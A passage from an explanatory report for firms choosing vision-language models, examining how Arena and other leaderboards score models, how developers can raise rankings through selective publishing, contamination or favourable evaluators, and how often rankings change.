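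The main objection to style control is that length and quality often go together. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and may also be more accurate. The regression could attribute votes to length when voters were rewarding the reasoning, which would unfairly lower the score of a model whose long answers are useful. LMSYS acknowledges this and proposes randomised trials, which could vary the length of answers directly. Style control also adjusts only for features that are easy to count, so a model with a warm or flattering tone keeps whatever advantage the tone gives it.

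Arena publishes the Vision ranking both with and without style control, and the adjusted version appears to be the default. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, without style control, the default on its Search board because style affected votes differently there. This suggests that adjusted scores were the default on its other boards.

Which version suits a buyer depends on who will read the answers. A firm that builds a public chat assistant may want the unadjusted scores, since its customers may well share the voters' taste for long answers. The adjusted scores are better for a firm that extracts totals from invoices, where length has no value. A model whose score drops sharply after adjustment may rank as high as it does partly because its answers are long.

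### Whether voters agree with experts

*VisionArena* checked its users' votes by having four doctoral students label 516 English battles, up to five for each pair of models, according to which answer they preferred. In the 100 battles that three students judged, they agreed with users 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time, excluding ties. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the students' agreement with users was about four fifths of the way from chance to their agreement with one another.

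The students' votes also produced a similar ranking. Its Spearman correlation with the users' ranking was 0.87, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. With 17 models, this means that a model's place typically differed by about two and a half between the two rankings. Much of that difference could be chance, because each model appeared in only about 60 of the students' battles. But a high correlation was also easier to get because the models varied so much in quality. They ranged from GPT-4o to Phi 3 Vision, a small model that lost nearly all its battles, and almost any sensible judge would rank GPT-4o higher. The correlation is therefore good evidence that users can separate strong models from weak ones, but much weaker evidence about the order of the top three.

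These results support votes as a measure of preference, because they show that voters are not choosing arbitrarily and that a more expert group has similar tastes. They do not show that the preferred answers are correct, because the students reported which answers they preferred and did not grade them against a key. If two answers give totals for a receipt that differ by one digit, and the one with the wrong total includes a helpful list of dishes, a user and a student may both choose it. Their agreement would still count as evidence that votes are reliable. *VisionArena* describes its ranking as a measure of preference that complements tests of objective correctness.

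One of its hard examples shows how voters can miss an error. A user asked for an explanation of a joke about the square root of a cat, in which the pattern on a cat's fur looks like a second cat. None of the three leading models identified the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro Exp explained the joke as a marking that looked like a square root sign, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained it as a stretched picture of the cat. A voter who also missed the pattern could easily have picked one of these wrong explanations as the winner.

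Users who notice that both answers are wrong can vote "both bad", and they did so in 19% of the battles. These votes are the closest thing in the data to a measure of failure, but the ranking counts them as ties. A leaderboard would be more useful to buyers if it also listed each model's "both bad" rate by category, though the rate would depend partly on which models each one was paired with.

### Predicting the votes with a judge model

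A developer who wants an Arena score for a new model has to wait days or weeks for enough votes. VisionArena-Bench is a fixed set of 500 prompts designed to predict the result more quickly. Its designers took single-turn English conversations from the VisionArena dataset, grouped them by topic and drew equally from each group, so a rare topic has as much weight as a common one.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, then compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on a five-point scale. It judges every pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, to reduce any bias towards the first or second answer. The same Bradley-Terry calculation turns these judgements into scores.

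The designers compared the resulting order of 16 models with the live leaderboard of 23 October 2024. The Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order, was 0.897, so about 6 of the 120 pairs were in the wrong order. For WildVision-Bench, an earlier set of this kind, it was 0.692, or about 18 pairs.

The benchmark is therefore a cheap way to estimate how popular a model will be, at least among models as far apart as those 16. It is less useful as a test of accuracy, because it aims to reproduce users' preferences, including any for long answers. The five-point scale also records which answer the judge prefers, not whether either is right. A buyer could still use the method by having a judge model compare candidates on the firm's own prompts.

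### Other voters, other rankings

Arenas with similar designs can still attract different requests. Lu and colleagues found that most questions in the WildVision arena asked for recognition, description or analysis. When *VisionArena* grouped WildVision's chats by topic, it found narrow clusters, such as rice leaf diseases, shock absorber assemblies and a cartoon dog, with many duplicate prompts. A few people working on one project can apparently account for a noticeable share of a small arena's traffic.

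A larger contrast comes from China. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched in September 2024 and promoted on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to reach people outside the technical community. The site has separate arenas for text, questions about images, and generated pictures and video. Of about 2,000 text prompts that the team labelled by hand, 68% were requests for information or explanations, 13% were requests for writing and only 8% were about programming. The published breakdown shows that the site attracts a different public, but it does not cover the image prompts, so it does not show how that public uses images.

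FlagEval-Arena lets users choose between "better" and "much better", and 15% of its votes were ties, compared with 36% in a sample from the Berkeley arena. Zheng and colleagues think the extra option is the most likely cause, because hesitant voters can express a slight preference instead of declaring a tie. Fewer ties can widen the gaps between scores, so a 30-point lead may mean different things on the two sites.

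FlagEval's users also strongly preferred models that answered quickly over models that reasoned at length first. The team eventually built a separate mode for users willing to wait. A shop assistant with a customer waiting might share the preference for speed, but a firm that processes invoices overnight has no reason to.

Style control brought the scores of the site's text models closer together and spread those of its vision-language models slightly further apart. Zheng and colleagues suggest that questions about images test visual ability more directly and so reveal larger differences between models. They also warn against concluding that voters simply reward formatting, since the models with well-formatted answers on their site usually gave more thorough answers too.

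A model's rank in a given language can differ between text and images. Zheng and colleagues found that the Claude 3.5 models were among the strongest in English but not in Chinese, and that the Berkeley arena's Chinese rankings agreed. In *VisionArena*, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second of 17 models on Chinese conversations about images. The comparison is rough, because FlagEval-Arena included many more Chinese models and *VisionArena* had relatively few Chinese votes. Still, a Chinese firm that ruled out Claude for image work because of its rank on Chinese text could have missed one of the better models.

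## How a model can rise in a ranking without getting better

A model's published score can reflect how many versions the developer tried, which one it chose to publish, what data it used for training and who ran the ranking. Any of these can raise a model's rank without making it more useful to a buyer.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model in an arena under ten code names, and each takes part in 1,000 battles. The true score of every copy is 1200, but chance will push some scores above that and some below. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 study by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, calculates the size of this noise. After n battles against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation of an Arena score is about 347/√n points, which is 11 points for 1,000 battles. The highest of the ten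 scores will be about 17 points too high on average, so a developer who publishes only that score will typically list a 1200 model at about 1217.

The table shows the average gain from luck alone.

| Identical copies tested | 1,000 battles each | 3,000 battles each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 16 | 19 | 11 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

First and fourth place were 14 points apart in Arena's Vision table of March 2026, so luck of this size could change the order at the top.

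Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names. Arena gives them the scores privately and publishes scores only for the models they release. To find out how much developers used this option, the researchers ran a script on the text arena from January to March 2025 that asked the models in about 5,900 battles who they were. They identified 10 private models from Google, 7 from Amazon and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

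The researchers also found 35 private models on the Vision board, in about 500 battles between 9 and 28 March. Sixteen were Meta models that they had not seen on the text board, which brought Meta's total to 43. These counts are estimates because the researchers relied on the models' own replies. They attributed one of the 16, code-named "helix", to Meta from a single reply, and they could not identify the developers of 14 other private models.

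### How much selection is worth

The researchers also simulated a developer whose variants differ in true score. They drew each variant's true score from a bell curve centred on 1200 and kept the highest. The main text reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but an appendix to the revised version gives 50 points from 20. Both figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. The first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

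LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes this objection and notes that the researchers chose the spread themselves instead of taking it from arena data. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation conflates luck with choosing a better model, and that benchmarks should help developers find their best model. Both objections are correct. The simulation uses true scores, so voters would prefer the selected variant by that margin. LMArena's own simulation put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above.

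In practice, a developer's gain would come from both luck and real differences between variants. If 27 variants have true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points and each gets 3,000 votes, the best measured score will be about 42 points above the average variant's true score. About 38 of those points come from a real difference in popularity and 4 from luck. With 1,000 votes each, the gain would be about 46 points, with 11 from luck.

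Most of the gain is real only in the sense that voters prefer the chosen variant. If all 27 variants read invoices equally well, the developer can gain 38 points by picking the one with the most likeable answers, even though it reads no more invoices correctly than the others. LMArena has argued that testing is good when it helps models suit the preferences of millions of people, but that does not help a firm that needs correct invoice totals.

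The researchers also tried selection on the live arena. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere vision-language model, without telling the arena they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the scores did not differ meaningfully because their margins of error were roughly 20 to 27 points. A 17-point gap is about what chance would produce, but a developer who could choose which score to publish would still have picked 1069 and ranked four places higher.

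Two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059 in the arena, and nine other models ranked between them. Cohere's internal tests had rated both versions as strong candidates for release. A developer with two strong versions has to choose one anyway, and an arena result gives it a reason to choose the one voters like.

### Unequal access to tests and data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing of many variants as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies, and found no private models from academic laboratories. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

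LMArena's reply is only partly convincing. It also promised that a future version of the policy would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version did not make this clear. The Cohere example is weak too, because Cohere had never tested private variants before the study, according to the study itself.

The study also found that some models appeared in far more battles than others. GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that the researchers sampled on 28 February 2025, while the highest daily share for any model from Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. This comparison has its own selection problem, because the highest daily share tends to rise with the number of models and days sampled, and OpenAI and Google had far more models than Reka. LMArena answered that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users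 a better experience.

The estimates for the whole period are more reliable. Google received about 19% of all the arena's data and OpenAI about 20%. LMArena objected that an early version of the study put the share of open models at 8.8%, when the correct figure was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about the definition of "open". The revised study gives 8.9% for models with fully open licences and 29.7% for models that anyone can download under more restrictive terms, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

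Access to the data matters because developers can train on it. A developer that runs its own model for the arena sees every prompt the model receives, and testing more variants brings in more prompts. To estimate the benefit, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere language model, varying only the share of training data that came from the arena. They then compared the copies with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

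| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell slightly. The training therefore made the model better at arena-style requests without making it more knowledgeable.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a judge model rather than by human votes, so the result does not show that a model's Arena score would double or even rise. That is correct, but ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with the arena's, so some gain in votes seems likely. The size of that gain is much less certain, because a leading developer's model has probably already learned most of what it can from such data, and the experiment used only text. Users also repeat text prompts (7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared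 word for word in January 2025), whereas a repeated question about a new photograph is harder to prepare for.

Finally, the study found that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models by March and April 2025, though its public code listed only 47 as retired. The researchers call the rest silent removals and argue that they hurt open models most. About 88% of open models had gone, compared with 80% of proprietary ones, but this difference is modest, and many of the missing models were probably just old.

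Removing a model can still distort scores if users' requests change, because the Bradley-Terry calculation treats old and new battles alike. For example, an early model that was good at Russian would not benefit if Russian prompts became more common after its removal. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and it went straight to second place on Arena's text board. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they did not find it better than models ranked below it. Arena had ranked a different version, "optimized for conversationality", that Meta had not released to the public.

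The arena listed Meta's model as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. The arena's team wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The team published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves, and it added the downloadable version of Maverick to the arena.

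Maverick's case is more serious for a buyer than ordinary selection, because its score came from a model that no buyer could get. If a developer tests 27 variants and releases the winner, the buyer at least gets the model that voters preferred.

A smaller mismatch can arise from the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose this prompt for their public models. The current policy omits that permission but does not forbid the practice. A buyer who uses the same model with a different prompt may get answers in a different style.

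### What Arena has changed

Arena has since adopted some of the study's recommendations. LMArena's amended *Chatbot Arena Policy* allows all developers to test multiple variants and commits LMArena to publishing a list of models retired from 15 June 2025 onwards. It also commits LMArena to releasing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that others can reproduce the scores. The 2026 versions omit this commitment and refer to releasing "a fraction" of the data.

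After the Maverick case, Arena also tightened its rules on early releases. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must now confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

To deal with luck in private tests, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag on 18 September 2025. It marks the score of any model that was tested anonymously before its release, until the model has enough new votes. Arena had originally proposed the tag only for developers that tested more than ten models at once, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The adopted rule covers more models but does not specify how many votes are enough.

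New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck if the earlier votes still count. A score that is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes would be about 6 points too high after 6,000 votes and about 1 point too high after 30,000. In March 2026, even some models near the top of the Vision board had fewer than 3,000 votes.

Scoring each released model only on votes cast after its release would remove this luck. Arena can do this. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on the Vision and Document boards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

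The study's first two recommendations were that Arena permanently publish the scores of all private variants and set a public limit on their number, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither. It still gives the results to the developer privately, and the only limit it states is the capacity of its system. Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing the unpublished scores, which both encourage developers to game the leaderboard and hide useful information about how good their models usually are. A buyer who sees a new model in first place still cannot find out whether it was the developer's only entry or the best of 30 variants.

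Cohere has an interest in this dispute, as the study discloses, because its models compete in the arena. Its researchers began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its rivals. The study's counts of private models and its training experiment do not depend on trusting Cohere's motives, but its description of Arena's policies as favouritism is an interpretation.

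### Contamination of fixed vision tests

If the questions and answers of a fixed test are in a model's training data, its score can rise even if the developer doesn't choose among variants. This contamination can be accidental, because developers collect training data from the web, where many public tests are available. They often do not disclose what they collected. A model that has memorised the answers will score higher on the test but do no better on a buyer's images.

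Developers can search their training data for test questions, but images make the search harder. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that removing every example that matches on the image alone or the text alone would discard legitimate training data. Different datasets often use the same photograph with different questions, and a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" appears with thousands of unrelated charts.

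The study's filter first searches for matching images, then compares the text, and removes an example only if both match. For tests with no useful text to compare, such as those that ask a model to locate an object, the filter uses the image alone and requires a near-perfect match. The filter cannot remove what the underlying language model learned before its training included images, so a model may have seen the text of a question even if the filter worked perfectly.

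Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they have to infer contamination from a model's answers. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* (Park, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing the image so that the right answer changes too. In one example, a road sign shows a speed limit of 35, and an image generator redraws the scene with a limit of 45 but keeps the rest of the composition. A model that has memorised the question is likely to answer 35 instead of reading the new sign and answering 45.

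To check the method, they trained two downloadable models on test questions, so they knew which models were contaminated. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-7B on MMStar, one of the eight tests in OpenCompass's default average. People removed altered images that had no clear answer, which left about a third of the questions.

| Training on the test | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
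| None | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| One pass | 89.9% | 60.4% |
| Two passes | 98.0% | 55.0% |
| Three passes | 99.0% | 56.0% |

Training a small model once on the test questions raised its score by 28 points, to above 82.1%, the best MMStar score among OpenCompass's top ten in September 2025. The two scores come from different sets of questions, but the gain is far larger than the gaps between leading models. On the altered images, the contaminated model did worse than the clean one, so the training had also damaged its ability to answer from the picture.

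Park and colleagues treat a model as contaminated if it scores lower on the altered images than on the originals. This rule could miss mild contamination because the altered questions are easier. The clean model gained 16 points on them, so a slightly contaminated model could gain 5 points and pass. Training only on the test also exposes a model to it far more than a few leaked questions among billions of other examples would. The experiment therefore shows how large the effect can be, but doesn't measure its size in the models that firms buy.

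Two checks that earlier sections described for other purposes are poor at detecting whether a model was trained on the test. CircularEval, which rotates the answer options, lowered the score by 6 points for both the clean Qwen model and the one trained on the test for two passes. The latter still scored 92%, so CircularEval offers little protection against memorised answers. Asking the questions without images also failed in one case. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 9% without images after three passes through the test, compared with 19% for the clean version, so a low score without images does not prove that a model has never seen the test.

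### How large the problem is

Estimates for real models are much less certain. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) describes the broadest study, MM-Detect, from 2025. MM-Detect found signs of contamination across twelve models, some of them proprietary, on five general tests, including MMStar. Some signs involved text alone, and others involved images and text together.

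The medical study gives a reason to treat such signs with caution. It applied four detection methods to four downloadable models on three medical tests. On one test, SLAKE-En, the medical models appeared to be contaminated. The study then added BLIP-2, an older general model that could not plausibly have trained on the same medical questions. It showed the same signs, so the method was probably detecting something other than contamination on that test. Two of the four methods proved unreliable when used alone on small groups of models.

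The evidence was stronger for OmniMedVQA, another medical test, where one method appeared to pick out leaked text in a public copy. The SLAKE-En result shows why researchers need a control model before they conclude that other models are contaminated. It would be useful to check MM-Detect's findings in the same way.

None of these studies gives a reliable estimate of how many points contamination adds to the scores of leading commercial models. Contamination changes a ranking only if it raises some models' scores more than others'. A model that ranks much higher on old public tests than on new or private ones may have benefited from contamination, although the tests may also measure different skills.

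### Organised voting

Arenas avoid most contamination because users keep submitting new images, but their votes can be manipulated. People who can recognise a model's answers could vote for it, or against a rival, regardless of quality. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites several studies that found such attacks feasible at low cost, though it did not look for actual cases. These votes are most likely to change a ranking where scores are close.

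Arena filters out arbitrary voters and questions about a model's identity. It also tries to block automated voting and limits the number of votes from one internet address. In July 2025, the identity filter removed less than 4% of votes. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings changed very little. This is mildly reassuring, but the filters may miss some manipulation.

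### Evaluators who do business with developers

Keeping test questions private protects them from contamination, but readers must trust the organisation that holds them. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, examine cases where that organisation also works for the developers. Their main example is Scale AI, which ran private leaderboards while listing OpenAI and Cohere, two of the developers it ranked, as customers. A company that sells training data has a reason to design tests on which its customers do well.

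Bias can also arise when everyone acts in good faith. If the same experts write training answers for one developer and later grade models, they may prefer the model that learned to write as they do. Bansal and Maini simulated this by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for two evaluation companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers, then had both GPT-4o and Claude compare the two copies on about 800 new requests.

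Comparing the two copies, GPT-4o preferred its own student model 51% of the time, and Claude preferred its own 61% of the time. In arena-style scores, GPT-4o's student was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude judged. Changing the evaluator alone therefore moved the gap by 88 points, more than three times the distance between first and fifth place on the March 2026 Vision board.

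The experiment cannot show which evaluator was biased, because it had no independent measure of which copy was better. It also replaced human experts with AI models, which are known to favour their own writing. Bansal and Maini say they saw no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. The result applies more directly to leaderboards that use a judge model, where a buyer should check whether one of the competing developers made the judge.

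Arena is in a similar position to Scale AI, since it sells evaluation services to developers whose models it ranks. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an investment research note, argues that Arena has a strong reason to be fair because the paid service uses the same voting system as the public leaderboard, so any suspicion of favouritism would reduce the value of what it sells. The argument is somewhat persuasive about openly changing scores for a customer, but less so about policies that help large customers without looking like favouritism, such as letting them test many variants and keep the results private.

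Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to the developers they rank and separate the staff who sell data from those who run the tests. Disclosure would let a buyer give more weight to a ranking when an evaluator with different customers reached the same result, though it would not remove the conflict of interest.

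## How often rankings change, and why

A firm that draws up a shortlist in February may not sign a contract until summer, and the ranking will have changed by then. Some changes will come from better models, but others will come from extra votes, new scoring rules, renamed entries or harder tests, and may have nothing to do with the quality of the models on the shortlist.

### Five weeks on the Vision board

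On 6 February 2026, Arena's Vision table had 94 models and 654,886 votes. By 13 March, Arena had added eight models and removed none. The table had also gained 39,316 votes, or about 1,100 a day. Three of the new models ranked in the top six, and the other five ranked between 14th and 71st.

The next table tracks the five models that led on 6 February. The label in brackets is the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works on a problem before it answers.

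| Model | 6 February | 13 March |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1st, 1289 | 1st, 1288 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2nd, 1277 | 4th, 1274 |
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 3rd, 1257 | 7th, 1252 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (minimal) | 4th, 1256 | 5th, 1261 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 5th, 1252 | 8th, 1249 |

None of the five models' scores moved by more than 5 points, which is within the margin of error for each. GPT-5.2 still fell four places, because three new models entered above it and the minimal version of Gemini 3 Flash, which had been one point behind, overtook it. Further down the ranking, Kimi K2.5 Instant gained 11 points but slipped from 10th to 11th. A firm with these models on its shortlist had no reason to drop any of them in March, though it might have wanted to add one of the new ones.

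The Vision table of 13 March also lacked some important models. Arena's changelog shows that Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text board on 6 February but the Vision board only on 31 March. Anthropic's best model in the table ranked 26th, so a buyer who judged the company by that rank would have been judging its older models.

The changelog is also incomplete. It omits three of the eight models that joined the Vision board in those five weeks, two from Alibaba and one from xAI. The Gemini 4 models could therefore have joined the board even though the changelog doesn't record it.

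### One model's fall from third to sixth

One of the newcomers came from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. It appears in Arena's log as dola-seed-2.0-preview, the only ByteDance model listed there as joining the Vision board. Each table has a single ByteDance entry, so these entries all refer to the same model.

| Date in 2026 | Rank | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, 15 February | 3rd | 1267 ± 16 | 1,491 |
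| Arena, 20 February | 4th | 1263 ± 16 | 1,571 |
| Arena, 13 March | 6th | 1254 ± 12 | 3,076 |

A later copy of the table, in CodeSOTA's *AI Vision Arena* (2026), has the model back in fifth place with a score of 1261 ± 11. The copy must date from 19 March or later, because it includes a Grok model added that day.

The ByteDance model lost three places, two of them to newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a chat version of GPT-5.2. It lost the third because its own score fell below that of an older Google model. Had it kept its original 1267 points, it would have been fifth on 13 March.

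The fall of 13 points is not strong evidence that the first score was wrong. The two scores are not independent, because the later one includes the earlier votes, so the 95% margin for the change is roughly √(16² − 12²), or 11 points. Models with no new votes also fell by one or two points, so that part of the fall reflects a shift in the whole table. The remaining 11 points or so are about the most that chance would usually produce, and the model then regained 7. When a new model enters near the top on 1,500 votes, its score is also more likely to be too high than too low, so a small fall afterwards is normal.

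### How long leaders stay first

| Board | Leader | When it was seen in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | GPT-4o | 10–25 June 2024 |
| Vision | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 October 2025 |
| Vision | Gemini 3 Pro | Launch in November 2025 to late March 2026 |
| Text | Claude Fable 5 | Weeks ending 2 August and 6 September 2026 |
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon | Weeks ending 15, 22 and 29 November 2026 |

GPT-4o led the first image ranking, by Chou and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Arena's October 2025 table and probably stayed first until Gemini 3 Pro joined six weeks later, on 18 November. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)* reported Gemini 3 Pro in first place around its launch. The model also led all five tables from February and March, so it seems to have held the lead for at least four months.

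Gemini 2.5 Pro was ninth by 13 March, although its score had risen from 1241 to 1248. All eight models above it had joined the leaderboard since October.

IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 was first on the text board at the start of August, with 1509 points, and again in early September, with 1507. By mid-November it was fifth with 1504 points, 18 behind Gemini 4 Argon, which joined the board on 30 September and probably took the lead from it.

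These are minimum durations because there are gaps between the tables. A buyer could work out the exact durations from Arena's public ranking history, which gives the date of each table.

The model that leads Arena's Vision board in March is unlikely to be a good guide to the board in December. Arena's log and Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the log's later entries, record at least 45 additions to the board between 19 March and 19 November, or five to six a month. Some of these are the same model with different settings. Even so, a firm that takes six months to choose a supplier can expect about 30 additions in that time.

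### Scores that change without new votes

A model's Arena score can change even when its vote total doesn't. Microsoft's Phi-3 Vision had 1,401 votes in both October 2025 and March 2026, but its score rose from 878 to 883. GPT-4.5 Preview rose from 1220 to 1226 while its total stayed at 2,925 votes. Arena estimates all models' scores together, so new votes between other models can move these scores, and so can changes to Arena's filters.

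Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 7 points over those five months, but this doesn't show that voters came to like it more, because other models with unchanged vote totals also gained between 4 and 9 points. A buyer should compare two models within one table, not a score saved in October with one published in March.

Scores can also shift when Arena changes its rules. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently and warned of larger swings on boards with fewer votes. The Vision board is one of the smaller ones, with about 694,000 votes in March, compared with 9.2 million on the text board in November. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from interrupted direct chats, including those from the previous two months, and warned that the scores of models active in that period might move slightly.

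Since August 2025, the vote totals have included battles against models that no longer appear in the table, so a jump in a model's total around that date does not necessarily mean that more people used it.

Removing a model moves every model below it up one place. In June 2026, for example, Arena's Vision leaderboard replaced a preview of Qwen3.7 Plus with the finished version. But many old models stay in the table long after they stop receiving votes. GPT-4.5 Preview still held 18th place in March.

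### Arrivals and exits on the text board

Weekly reports exist for Arena's text board. They cannot show which model is best with images, but they do show how much of the apparent change comes from labels and cut-offs. IT之家 reported these changes in November 2026:

| Week ending | Reported as new | Reported as gone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 1st | – |
| 22 November | Gemini 4 Neon (High), 3rd; Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 7th; Gemini 4 Hydrogen (High), 18th | Claude Opus 4.8 (High) |
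| 29 November | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh), 3rd; Gemini 4 Hydrogen (xHigh), 17th; Claude Opus 4.8 (High), 30th | – |

The last row contains no new models. Gemini 4 Neon (High) had 5,555 votes and 1513 points, and a week later Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) had 5,611 votes and 1512 points. A separate entry would have started with no votes, so Arena had almost certainly just changed the label. Hydrogen's label changed in the same way, and its score stayed at 1490.

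Claude Opus 4.8 probably stayed on the board. It had been 27th before three models entered above it, and IT之家's reports seem to cover only the top 30. The full text board that Arena (2026) published on 22 November listed 427 models.

Tiny changes in score can also move a model several places on this board. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 24th to 29th to 27th in three weeks as its score went from 1485 to 1482 to 1483. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, found the best models of four companies within 25 points of one another in March. By late November, the whole top ten was within 26 points. The top ten on the Vision board of 13 March covered 43 points, so small changes in score should affect rank somewhat less there.

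A model can also stay first without gaining votes. Gemini 4 Carbon's total fell from 4,273 votes to 4,255 over the three weeks, presumably because Arena filtered some out, while Gemini 4 Argon gained about 8,000. Carbon led by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 11, and that margin will hardly shrink without more votes.

### Settings and names

Arena often ranks one model several times, once for each reasoning setting. In the Vision table of 13 March, GPT-5.2 ranked seventh on its high setting, with a score of 1252, and 15th on its default setting, with 1235. The 17-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of 14 points. A firm that chooses the model for the higher score but deploys the default setting gets the version ranked 15th. Both settings have the same price per token, but a higher setting usually produces more tokens, so each answer costs more.

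Copies of a leaderboard can leave out how much a model was set to reason. CodeSOTA lists an entry called "gemini-3-flash-thinking" 16 points below plain Gemini 3 Flash. This appears to be the entry that Arena's log calls "thinking-minimal", in which the model reasons as little as possible, so the gap probably doesn't show that reasoning made the model worse.

In March 2025, Willison warned that building software on chatgpt-4o-latest was risky because OpenAI tended to change the model behind that name without notice. Arena's table identifies the version by adding a date, as in "chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326". CodeSOTA's copy leaves out the date, so a buyer who uses the undated name may get a different version from the one people voted on.

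In March 2026, Arena reused a model name on its image-editing leaderboard. It added a date to the name of an older version of Grok Imagine and gave the undated name to the newest version. Anyone who looked up the undated name in tables from before and after the change would have been comparing two different models.

An unannounced update to a model is more dangerous to a firm than a new model taking first place, because the firm's own results can change while the model's public rank stays the same. If the developer offers a dated version, the firm should specify it in the contract and in its software.

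### Replacing tests that have become too easy

Rankings on fixed tests usually change less often than arena rankings, but the tests become less useful as scores approach the maximum. Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be very hard for AI, and that tests meant to last for years now saturate within months. MMBench was already saturated by September 2025.

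It is unclear how often OpenCompass updates the Open VLM Leaderboard, as Hugging Face, which hosts it, gives no update date. The table that Duan and colleagues published dates from 17 September 2025, nearly 15 months ago, and the live version may well be newer. OpenCompass has put many of its newer tests on separate leaderboards, so the old average stays comparable over time but still includes the saturated tests.

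Replacing a test makes an average more informative, but the new average can't be compared with older ones. Suppose model A averages 80 across eight tests, including 88 on MMBench, and model B averages 79, including 87 on MMBench. The leaderboard then replaces MMBench with a harder test, on which A scores 40 and B scores 55. A's average falls to 74 and B's to 75. Neither model has changed, but both look worse and B now leads. A new model that enters with 76 is ahead of both, although a buyer who remembers A's old 80 might think the new model is behind A.

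The buyer can compare the models fairly on the seven tests that stayed the same, or wait until the leaderboard has run the old models on the new test. Under OpenCompass's rule for missing results, an old model that nobody reruns would no longer have an average and would drop to the bottom of the table.

Sometimes a measure stops working because models have improved. Arena's agent board used to measure how quickly a model recovered from a failed command. A model that never failed got no credit, so in October 2026 Arena began counting failures per command instead, and many scores shifted. In November it retired a measure of how often models call tools that don't exist, because the leading models now rarely do so. According to Releasebot, Arena also tied the board's scores to a fixed set of established models, so that a score no longer falls just because the average competitor has improved.

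Numbered releases make such changes easier to follow. RISE's *Which language model works best with your data?* (2026), a leaderboard from the University of Basel, tests models on historical and recent documents, from medieval manuscripts to duty rosters. Its release of 3 November 2026 has a version number and a count of what RISE added, changed, removed and fixed. RISE also deposits dated copies of the data, so a firm can record which version it used. RISE has tested 158 models since 2025 but counts only 121 of them, about three-quarters, as current.

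### When a change is a reason to retest

A buyer should judge whether a new leader is really ahead by comparing it with the model the firm has chosen, not with the second-place model. If the two models' scores have margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin for the gap between them is about √(m₁² + m₂²). The first two comparisons below are from the Vision board and the last two are from the text board.

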